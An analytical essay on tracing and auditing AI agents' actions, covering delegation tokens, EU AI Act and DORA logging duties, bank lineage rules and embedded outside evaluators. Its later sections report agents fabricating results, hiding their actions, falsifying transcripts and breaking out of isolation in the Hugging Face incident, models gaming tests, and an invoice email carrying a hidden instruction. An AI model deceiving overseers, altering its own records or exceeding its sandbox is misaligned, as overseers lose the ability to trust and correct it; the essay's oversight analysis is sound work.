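An instance also has to be connected to someone who can answer for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking it to the agent or its actions. The paper compares this to a car's number plate, which connects the car to a driver through a registry. The identity does not have to be public.

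South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe how to do this with two existing standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service access to another without handing over a password, and OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the user is. For the payment, the process would work as follows:

1. The clerk logs in with an identity provider, which issues a token with information about the clerk.
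2. The clerk registers the agent, which gets a token of its own with a unique identifier.
3. The clerk signs a delegation token. It refers to both of the other tokens and contains the agent's permission, its limits and an expiry time.
4. The payment service checks the tokens before it lets the agent pay.

A valid delegation token shows that an agent was allowed to pay, but not that it paid the right account. The permission in the table above, for example, authorised the agent to make the wrong payment. If the clerk's rule had allowed payments only to accounts in the supplier file, software enforcing it could have refused the account in the email. South and colleagues consider instructions in ordinary language too ambiguous to enforce on their own, so they suggest that a language model translate them into fixed rules for the user to check.

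For hand-offs between agents, South and colleagues propose that the second agent reply with a precise statement of how it interprets its permissions, for example that it may read two columns of a transactions table. The user or the first agent approves this statement, and the software logs it. The second agent can also return a receipt that lists its actions and the data it used. In the currency example, the receipt could show the old exchange rate, but it would be the other company's account of what its own agent did.

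Limits also have to hold when several agents act at once. Suppose the manufacturer allows its agents to spend €20,000 a day in total, and two of them each try to pay €12,400 at the same moment. If each agent only checked the remaining limit, both payments could go through, for a total of €24,800. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) prevents this by reserving the amount before it issues a single-use permission. It checks an agent's authority against the same company record that it uses for employees, so the firm does not have to maintain separate rules for agents.

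### Standards work in 2026

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft for a project on agent identity. The project would link users to their agents and log actions under the agent's own identity. Much of the draft consists of questions, including how to connect an agent's action to a human authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. The project would start with agents inside organisations and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later, which could exclude some of the hardest cases of delegation between companies.

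*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses and has used them to plan a demonstration project. Two industry coalitions asked that identity links, the terms of each delegation and the context of each transaction be auditable, according to *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* (Kotz).

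The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has several overlapping proposals before it. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals that are both called AAuth. One has since become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while the other would extend OAuth. The IETF's OAuth group is also discussing drafts on agents, but *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) cautions that discussing a draft does not mean accepting it as a standard. A company that buys agents from several suppliers therefore cannot yet expect them all to record delegation in the same way.

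### The cost to privacy

A record of whom an agent acts for also shows what that person does. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks why people want to identify agents and what identifying them means for the people they act for. South and colleagues acknowledge that in their design, an identity provider could see which services a person's agents use and build a detailed profile of that person.

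In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to give the user or agent a different identifier at each service. But this would make it harder for an investigator to follow an agent from one service to the next. They also suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and disclose it only when necessary, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The other party to a transaction would then not learn who the user is, but the intermediary's database would become a target for attackers and for governments that want to identify users.

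The privacy objection is much stronger for a private person's agent than inside a bank, where staff already sign in under their own names to approve figures. Chan and colleagues warn that losing anonymity could hinder whistleblowers, for example, and accept that identity binding may not be appropriate everywhere.

An identifier can also point to the wrong person. If an attacker's agent uses a stolen identifier, the person it was stolen from may lack the money or expertise to prove what happened. Chan and colleagues (2024) therefore advise against treating identifiers as the only or conclusive evidence.

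### Who bears the consequences

An outsider who deals with a company's agent usually wants to hold the company responsible. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for information its website chatbot had given a customer. South and colleagues regard the case as a sign that companies may be liable for what their agents do. They also cite the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a company can be bound by acts that a reasonable outsider would think it had authorised. It is uncertain how courts will apply such doctrines to AI agents. A verifiable delegation token would make it harder to dispute what the company had permitted.

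These rules do not settle who answers for a record inside the company. The clerk's name is in the record, so the clerk is the easiest person to blame. Chan and colleagues (2025) note that the employee who uses an agent could share responsibility with the managers who review its actions and with the company itself.

A human approval may be weak evidence of control. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users who get too many requests approve them without proper review. Suppose the clerk has 30 seconds to approve each of 120 payments, and the screen shows the supplier's name and the amount but not whether the account matches the supplier file. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which *Provable Authority* summarises, ties a user's signed authorisation to the contents of the transaction. That signature could let the manufacturer prove that the clerk authorised this exact payment,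 even though the clerk had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake.

To judge the clerk fairly, an auditor would need to know what was on the screen, how much time the clerk had and whether the clerk was free to refuse. The log should therefore include the approval request as the clerk saw it. If the request included a warning that the two account numbers differed, the clerk would bear much more responsibility.

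The banks' division of roles offers some protection here, because a function, rather than the employee who entered the data, must correct it, and named executives answer for the system as a whole. The manufacturer could likewise make its accounts department responsible for correcting the payment, and a named director responsible for the decision to let an agent pay invoices without checking the supplier file.

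## What laws, supervisors and companies require to be logged today

To divide responsibility in this way, the manufacturer would need a log of what its agent did, but no rule written for AI requires it to keep one. The European Union's AI Act requires logs only from systems it classes as high-risk, and paying invoices is not a high-risk use. British company law requires the manufacturer to record that it spent €12,400 and what the money was for, but not to record the email search or whether the agent opened the supplier file.

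### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The Act has two groups of high-risk systems. The first covers systems with listed uses, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, sorting job applications and identifying people at a distance by their faces. The second covers AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law, such as medical devices. The logging duties depend on the use, so they apply to an agent that assesses mortgage applicants but not to the agent that calculated the bank's exposure to the shipping group, which is a company rather than a person.

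The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the wording of the main duty. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to cover events that are relevant to three purposes:

- noticing when the system may have become dangerous or has changed substantially;
- helping the provider, the company that supplies the system, to monitor it after the sale;
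- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to monitor how it works in practice.

Article 12 specifies what the log must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. The log must record at least when each use started and ended, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list leaves out inputs that produce no match, so a camera system that fails to recognise someone can meet this minimum without keeping the image.

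For every other high-risk system, the provider must determine which events are relevant. The supplier of the mortgage agent could log each application, the decision, the time and any error message, and argue that this is enough to monitor the agent. An auditor would also need the values passed to each tool to find out which income figure the agent used. A regulator could reply that the log should help people notice problems such as the use of an outdated income figure. The text supports either reading because it requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system".

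*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* takes a stricter view, arguing that where people and AI work together, even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions, times and errors does not satisfy Article 12. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak human oversight, and such a log may show none of these. It would record all 120 of the clerk's hurried approvals but would not show that they meant very little. The paper is right that such logs can miss these failures, but its legal conclusion is less secure because Article 12 does not mention approvals or conversations outside biometric identification.

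### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. If the mortgage agent runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may hold the model's inputs while the lender holds the final decisions. Each must keep its own logs, but neither article requires a shared identifier that would let an auditor match them.

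A six-month retention period can also be too short for an agent with a memory. Suppose the mortgage agent saves a note about an applicant's income in March and uses it in August to refuse a loan. The applicant complains in October. The lender still has the August log, but it may already have deleted the March log, which would show where the income figure came from.

Banks and other financial institutions must store the logs with the documents they keep under financial services law, so the retention period may be longer for them. A bank that follows the financial rules on internal governance automatically meets the Act's duty to monitor the system. This is sensible if the bank's governance works, but supervisors repeatedly found weak governance when they examined banks' risk data.

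Article 26 also requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This gives an auditor someone to ask, but the requirement doesn't establish who has to correct a wrong decision.

### The delay to December 2027

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them six days before that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

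Many systems will be exempt even after those dates. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before that date. If a supplier launches a mortgage agent in November 2027, a lender could buy the same agent in 2029 and have no logging duty under the Act, as long as the design had stayed the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

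Agents rarely stay the same for long. If a supplier replaced the language model after four months, the exemption would depend on whether the new model counts as a significant change in design. A lender would be unwise to assume that it doesn't, since a different model can reach different decisions from the same application.

The amendment includes agentic AI in a list of technology codes for the bodies that will certify high-risk systems. This affects which bodies may assess an agent, but not what the agent must log. A more useful change for auditors allows the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to order a company under its supervision to retain the data and documents the Office needs to check compliance. Such an order can stop a company from deleting its logs, and a company that disobeys can be fined.

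### The standards are unfinished

Companies that follow an officially recognised European standard can presume they comply with the matching part of the Act. A standard could therefore supply the list of fields that Article 12 lacks. Two are in preparation. The European one is the draft prEN 18229-1, the first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and it covers logging. The committee sent it to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026.

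The other is an international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. It had reached the final draft stage by June, but neither text was finished then, according to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*. The catalogue entry for iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* describes common requirements and a shared information model for logged events, which are meant for companies to use with a risk management system.

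That entry gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition, which would leave companies less than six months before the first duties begin. The edition may appear sooner, since the entry still shows an earlier stage of drafting, and the project page for *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, labels the international text as a 2026 edition. A common information model would make it easier to combine a supplier's log with a lender's. But if companies choose which events to log based on their own risk assessments, two lenders could follow the same standard and keep very different records.

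### US bank guidance leaves agents out

On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced the guidance on model risk that American banks had worked under since 2011. Model risk is the danger of losing money because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC issued the same text as Bulletin 2026-13.

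According to the footnote, a bank should still use its ordinary risk management to decide what controls such systems need. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) similarly argues that banks must still address the risks even where regulators have given no definite guidance.

The exclusion has a limited effect on logging. SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theory, and leaves out simple arithmetic. The exposure calculation is simple arithmetic, so it would have been outside the guidance even if a person had done it. Where the guidance does apply, it recommends an inventory of models, documentation and regular testing. These describe how a model works in general, so they are closer to a bank's lineage map than to the trace of one run.

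The guidance could still apply to an agent indirectly. Suppose an agent uses a conventional statistical model to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, then applies the estimate to the wrong company. The guidance covers the statistical model and warns that even a sound model carries high risk if someone misapplies it. A bank that takes this warning seriously would want to record which agents call its models and what they do with the results.

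The interagency guidance on model risk management is not enforceable. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) notes that failure to follow it will not "alone" lead to supervisory criticism, although the agencies can act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models unsafely. The three agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

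In its April announcement, the OCC (2026) said the agencies planned to ask the public for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

### Examiners ask about agents anyway

The written guidance left agents out, but supervisors began to raise them with banks directly. By June, examiners were asking about AI during routine inspections, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators wanted to know whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. The report relies on unnamed sources and does not mention questions about logs.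 But a bank would find it hard to show that it controls an agent without records of what the agent has done.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Federal agencies had spent the year keeping AI agents outside their guidance, and that same month state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

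A later framework from the OCC (2026) partly fills this gap. It tells examiners how to evaluate banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. It explicitly includes agents and covers uses such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, with separate sections on accountability, documentation and auditability, outside suppliers and internal audit. The framework labels its controls and risk tiers illustrative, so they are a guide for examiners' questions and not a fixed list of what every bank must log.

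### Older rules that cover agents' records

Some of the strictest rules don't mention AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves or for customers, to keep business communications for at least three years and their main ledgers for at least six. An electronic system must either prevent records from being overwritten or keep an audit trail from which the firm can recreate any record that has been changed or deleted.

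If a broker's agent emails a customer about a bond and then places an order, the firm must keep the email and the order record, just as if an employee had produced them. It is much less clear whether the firm must also keep the text its software assembled for the language model, or the pages the agent read first. The rule covers internal communications as well as those with customers, but its drafters had memos between people in mind. An auditor might therefore find the recommendation but no record of what it was based on.

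FINRA, the industry body that oversees US broker-dealers, addressed agents more directly in its annual oversight report of December 2025. It warned that an agent's many steps can make an outcome hard to trace, and suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. For generative AI in general, it suggested that firms store prompts and outputs and record which model version they used and when. Following these suggestions is optional, but it would bring firms closer to a useful trace than following the binding rule does.

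Since January 2025, banks and other financial firms in the European Union have had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which aims to keep their computer systems working through failures and attacks. Under its detailed rules, a firm must log who gained access to its systems, what changed in them, how they operated and what network traffic they carried. It must also protect the logs against tampering and deletion, synchronise its clocks, and be able to detect when logging fails.

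DORA's requirement to detect failed logging helps with the gap that hash chains leave. Synchronised clocks would also have helped the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who had to estimate when agents acted. However, DORA's logs are more for security than for checking figures. In the exposure run, they could show that the agent's account read its memory and wrote to the exposure table, but they would not have to show that the calculation used a rate of 1.00.

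DORA also requires banks to secure, by contract, the right to inspect and audit any outside company whose service supports a critical or important function. A bank that lets another firm's sub-agent convert its currencies could use this right to ask for the exchange rate it used, provided the function counts as critical or important and the sub-agent's operator kept the record.

Other financial supervisors have relied on general duties or proposed broad guidance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. British firms must still keep orderly business records, and named senior managers are accountable for particular parts of the business. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that cover AI agents as well as older systems. Under the proposal, financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI, assess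 how much each use matters, and apply proportionate controls, such as human oversight and monitoring.

### The rules and the four audit questions

The rules cover different parts of the auditor's four questions:

| Rule | What happened, and from what data | Why | Complete and unaltered | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Events relevant to risk and monitoring; mostly no fixed fields | Explanations for people affected by some decisions | At least six months' storage; no tamper-evidence in the logging articles | Separate duties for provider and deployer; competent human overseers |
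| SR 26-2 | Agents out of scope | Agents out of scope | Agents out of scope | Agents out of scope |
| Rule 17a-4 | Business messages and transactions; intermediate steps doubtful | Not covered | Strong protection against changes; weak on steps that never became records | The broker-dealer |
| DORA | Access, changes and system operations | Not covered | Protection against tampering; detection of failed logging | The firm's management body |

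Article 86 of the AI Act requires the explanations in the first row. If a lender refuses a mortgage on the basis of a high-risk system's output, the applicant can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The lender could satisfy the applicant with a plausible account written by the agent. The article does not require the lender to replay the run to check whether the stated reason affected the decision.

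A European bank that used an agent for mortgages would have to follow both the AI Act and DORA, which fit together fairly well. The AI Act would require logs of the agent's behaviour, while DORA would require the bank to protect its logs and have contracts with its suppliers. But the bank could comply with both and still be unable to show which document the applicant's income figure came from, because neither law requires the bank to record that.

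The AI Act's logging duties don't apply to the exposure agent, but the figure it produces is risk data. The ECB therefore expects the bank to document the figure's lineage and name its owner, whether a person, a spreadsheet or an agent calculated it.

### What developers let customers record

The law mostly doesn't specify which fields a log must contain, so what an agent's log records depends largely on the product and its settings. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer business customers a compliance interface that lets them copy conversations and other activity into their own archives. This makes it easier to keep records beyond the developer's retention period, and the developer cannot change the archived copy. However, the copy is not an independent record of what happened, because it still comes from the developer's software.

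These interfaces may not cover every product. In early 2026 Anthropic told customers that its audit logs, compliance interface and data exports did not capture activity in Cowork, its agent for office work, and advised them not to use Cowork for regulated work. Without that warning, a company with an apparently full archive might have assumed that it included the agent's actions. A bank should ask whether the logs and exports cover each new agent it buys, and ask again after major updates.

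Buyers often cannot answer this question from public documents. The AI Agent Index reported that for many business agents it was unclear whether customers could monitor individual runs, and that 25 of its 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests. Missing documentation doesn't prove that a feature is missing, and a large customer may learn more in contract negotiations. A smaller firm, such as the manufacturer, is more likely to have to accept the standard settings.

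The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry group, has also proposed a label that would describe data and its sources before an AI system uses the data, similar to the nutrition label on food. *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the idea was starting to catch on in September 2026. A label on the bank's exchange-rate table could warn that the rate changes every day, but an analyst would still need the trace to find out that the agent had used a note from March instead.

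## The case for applying bank-style requirements to agents

None of these rules requires a firm like the manufacturer to be able to trace an agent's payment back to the email that supplied the account number. One way to close this gap would be to extend to agents what supervisors ask of large banks. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The bank requirements made risk figures easier to trace.
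2. An agent's run is similar enough to a bank's data flow for the same methods to work.
3. The facts that software can log answer an auditor's questions.
4. Someone independent can inspect the records and penalise a firm that falls short.
5. The benefit exceeds the cost.

The case depends more on independent inspection of the logs than on whether the bank requirements worked. Even if those requirements achieved little, similar ones might work for agents, provided the banks failed for reasons that don't apply to agents. But if nobody independent ever inspects the logs, a firm has little reason to keep them properly.

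### What the bank requirements achieved

The Basel Committee reported in 2023 that supervisors had rated the global banks higher on average in 2022 than in 2017. Some banks had reduced the number of systems they used or set up tools that produce reports on demand. A few had assigned owners to data at every stage.

However, only two of 31 banks fully complied. The principles also applied to most of the global banks at the same time, so nobody knows how the banks would have done without them. Computing became cheaper over those years, and a bank might have replaced its loan system anyway.

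Some banks joined the list of global banks later than others, so researchers could run a better test by checking whether these banks improved faster after joining than similar banks that stayed off the list. But the Committee keeps individual ratings anonymous, and supervisors would also have to rate the unlisted banks in the same way.

The low compliance figure is weak evidence of failure, since a bank that misses a single top rating doesn't count as compliant. But the higher average ratings don't show that the principles caused the improvement, so the premise is plausible but unproven. The banks' experience is more useful for showing what goes wrong. Old systems that did not connect to each other were one of the main obstacles, and a requirement for agents might work better if agents can avoid that problem.

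### How an agent differs from a data pipeline

A data pipeline is a set of programs that move and transform data in a fixed order, like the software behind the bank's exposure report. An agent's steps have no fixed order. If it has five tools and makes six tool calls, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sequences, even before counting the values it passes to each tool. Nobody could document every sequence in advance or put a quality check on each. But every sequence that ends in a payment uses the payment tool, so the manufacturer can put its checks and log there.

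An agent also transforms information in ways that nobody can check by recalculating. Any analyst who works out 124 + 50 − 30 will get 144, but two careful readers may disagree about whether a summary is faithful to its sources. This matters less when the agent must supply a precise value. The payment tool needs an account number and an amount, so the log can contain both exactly, but it cannot show whether the agent understood the documents it took them from.

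The most serious difference is that an agent may interfere with its own record. In May 2026 METR published a report on agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including fabricated results and attempts to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count doesn't show how common such behaviour is, but the incidents and the falsified transcripts from the Hugging Face attack show that an agent must not be able to alter its own log. Banks face a similar risk from employees who want to hide a loss. They separate duties, so that the person who makes a trade does not also confirm it with the other party.

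Agents are easier to trace than banks' data in one respect. An agent's tool calls are already digital messages that pass through other software, and a firm can log them from the first day. Banks had to piece together their lineage from old code, scanned documents and spreadsheets.

This advantage has limits. The bank's agent read its loan figure from the loan table, so its trace goes back only as far as that table. If the bank's own lineage for the figure is incomplete, nobody can explain the number. The advantage also shrinks the longer a firm uses agents without logging them. After five years, the firm will have a repair job much like the banks'.

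### Whether the logged facts are enough

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the causes of an agent's failures into three types and lists the information that investigators would need to tell them apart: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools. Applied to the €12,400 payment, the possible causes are:

- *Contextual:* a fraudster hid an instruction to the agent in the email. The auditor can look for it in the logged text.
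- *Cognitive:* the agent misunderstood what the clerk wanted. The log contains the instruction and the action, but someone has to judge whether the agent misread one before taking the other, perhaps with the help of replays.
- *System-related:* the model's training made it too trusting of emails. The manufacturer has no record of the training, so only the developer could investigate this.

Logs are therefore much better evidence of what happened than of why, but knowing what happened is often enough. The bank could correct the €149 million exposure, warn everyone who had used the figure and delete the old exchange rate without knowing why the agent had relied on its memory.

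In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a more basic doubt about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because their claims about whether people could lose control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. There is also no settled way to measure that risk, and a model may do well on the tests only because its training taught it to game them. Cotra, who was one of the Hugging Face investigators but writes here in a personal capacity, therefore wants investigators to work more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible so that others can judge it.

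This objection is strong against a general audit of whether a model is safe, but much weaker against a check of a single record. "The agent paid the account in the supplier file" is a precise claim that the bank statement can disprove, and a bank-style requirement would suit claims of this kind. The requirement would do harm if a firm presented a complete log as proof that its agent was safe.

### Who can inspect and who can penalise

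After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, METR called on AI companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. METR wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them closely. The Decoder reports that the researchers would find out which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training reinforced the behaviour.

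To do this, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also see how a model behaves after training without some of that data. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. Wijk and colleagues' investigation that August was one of these narrower ones, since they had six days and could not run the main model.

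Outside evaluators have gained more access since then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions. Earlier, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic had the right to block publication, though it made no redactions.

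Giving evaluators more access does not always give the public more evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its account of the redacted evidence.

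Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares its role to contract work. Apollo Research published its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

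| Evaluator | Team or duration | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Employee-like, including internal tools | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
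| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that several researchers said this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

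Transluce's terms include some useful protections. Transluce takes no payment, will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides how much more they may see.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its pilot as keeping that pledge. Without agreed standards for the work, a company could keep such a pledge while giving its evaluators very little access.

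Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that the company could withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

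The strongest objection to this premise concerns authority. METR can embarrass a company by publishing a critical report, but cannot fine it or restrict its business. Legal powers alone are not enough, since bank supervisors rarely used the strongest ones they had.

These evaluators also study the developers' models and will probably never look at the manufacturer's payment. Banks and brokers already have examiners who could inspect their agents' records, but the manufacturer's only outside reviewer may be an accountant who visits once a year. The premise is therefore strongest in finance and weak in most other industries.

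### The costs of full logging

Storage is probably the smallest cost. In the earlier example, a run with 50 model calls took up 100,000 tokens if the software saved each piece of text once. That is about 0.4 megabytes at four bytes per token. A firm with 10,000 such runs a day would collect about 1.5 terabytes a year. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, keeping a year's traces would cost about $30 a month, or about $750 if the software saved the full input at every call. Images and old database versions would add to the cost.

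Reading the traces costs far more. The Hugging Face investigators needed about $400,000 of computing for a single incident, plus their own time.

The effect on privacy is harder to measure. Suppose the agent's mailbox search returns 30 emails and only one contains the invoice. Another might be a colleague's sick note. If the software logs only the invoice, it protects the colleague, but an auditor cannot check whether one of the other 29 emails was a warning from the supplier about forged invoices. As a compromise, the software could log a hash and an identifier for each of the 29 and leave the text in the mailbox. An auditor with good reason could then open any email that had not been deleted and confirm that nobody had changed it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* lists privacy-aware auditing as an open problem.

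Trade secrets can hinder an ordinary audit too. The company that sold the agent may add its own instructions to every prompt and want to keep them secret. An instruction such as "prefer the most recent bank details" could explain the payment. The seller could show its instructions to the auditor in confidence, but the supplier would then have to trust the auditor's conclusion. Anthropic adds that some safety information could help malicious actors. Cotra points out that secrecy also makes it harder for companies to learn about one another's safety methods, which they do mainly from what others publish.

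Logging a tool call adds only milliseconds, but testing the log takes people's time. If validation takes a week, every update to the agent arrives a week late, including security fixes.

Firms may know very little about what their agents' mistakes cost them, so nobody can yet compare the overall costs and benefits. In a made-up example, the manufacturer's agents make 20,000 payments a year, and ten of them go wrong at an average loss of €5,000. If good traces help the firm avoid or recover half of that €50,000, they are worth €25,000 a year. Logging and checks would cost €10,000 at 50 cents per payment. Applying the same controls to the agents' 400,000 searches, notes and draft emails would cost another €200,000 and probably recover little more. This premise is therefore much easier to defend for a narrow set of records than for everything an agent does.

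### A requirement modelled on the banks'

A requirement that took account of both the banks' failures and these objections could have six clauses:

| Clause | What the firm must do | Bank failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cover records that move money, affect a person's rights or feed a reported figure | Banks chose their own scope and left out troublesome reports |
| Capture | Log each step with software the agent cannot control | Staff changed figures by hand without leaving a reliable trail |
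| Reconciliation | Compare traces with outside logs and explain every break | Some banks set tolerances arbitrarily, and unexplained differences hindered decisions |
| Owner | Name a function that corrects errors and a director who answers for the whole arrangement | Boards paid too little attention, and staff kept correcting the same data by hand |
| Validation | Have people who do not run the agent test its records | Banks rated themselves higher than their supervisors did |
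| Fire drill | Reconstruct a record within a day of an unannounced request | Banks with policies and committees still could not deliver figures on time |

The clause defining scope would be the hardest to write. If it covered only payments above €10,000, an agent could pay €12,400 in two parts and stay outside it, so the limit would have to apply to the total for each supplier. It would also be hard to tell in advance which inputs would matter. The agent's note about the exchange rate seemed unimportant in March but became part of a reported figure months later. A firm could keep all traces for a fixed period and, after that, only those that a consequential record depends on. It would also have to keep the trace behind any note for as long as the note stayed in the agent's memory.

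Validation requires the tester to choose the sample. On the Hugging Face investigators' second visit, OpenAI rather than the investigators had chosen it. A small manufacturer could not afford a validation team, but its accountant could pick ten payments a year and trace each one.

In a fire drill, an examiner might ask about the €12,400 payment. The manufacturer would then have 24 hours to produce the clerk's instruction, the agent's permission to pay, the email that supplied the account number and the bank's record of the transfer. It would not have to explain by then why the agent had ignored the supplier file, since questions about causes can take weeks to answer.

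The examiner would need to ask about more than one payment. If the manufacturer cannot reconstruct 5% of its payments, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 59 payments, the chance rises to 95%. Drills also help the firms that take part. The Basel Committee reports that some banks told supervisors they had learned from regular drills how to balance speed against accuracy and completeness.

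A failed drill also needs consequences. The ECB's milestones, with penalties for missing them, would be a better model than supervisory letters.

### Limiting what agents may do

A firm can restrict what an agent can do instead of recording everything it does. If the manufacturer's payment tool had accepted only accounts in the supplier file, the agent could not have paid the wrong one. A perfect log would only have helped explain the loss afterwards. Limits are more useful than records when an action is hard to reverse. Some of the systems in *From Agent Traces to Trust* go beyond a fixed list of accounts by tracking untrusted data through the run. Such a system could block a payment because its account number came from an email.

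But someone has to foresee a problem to write a rule against it. A limit on payments would not have stopped the bank's agent from using an outdated exchange rate. Strict limits also block legitimate actions, such as paying a supplier that really has changed banks.

Limits can also fail. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had meant its agents to work in isolation, but the company took at least a week after their first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI needed good records because its limits had failed.

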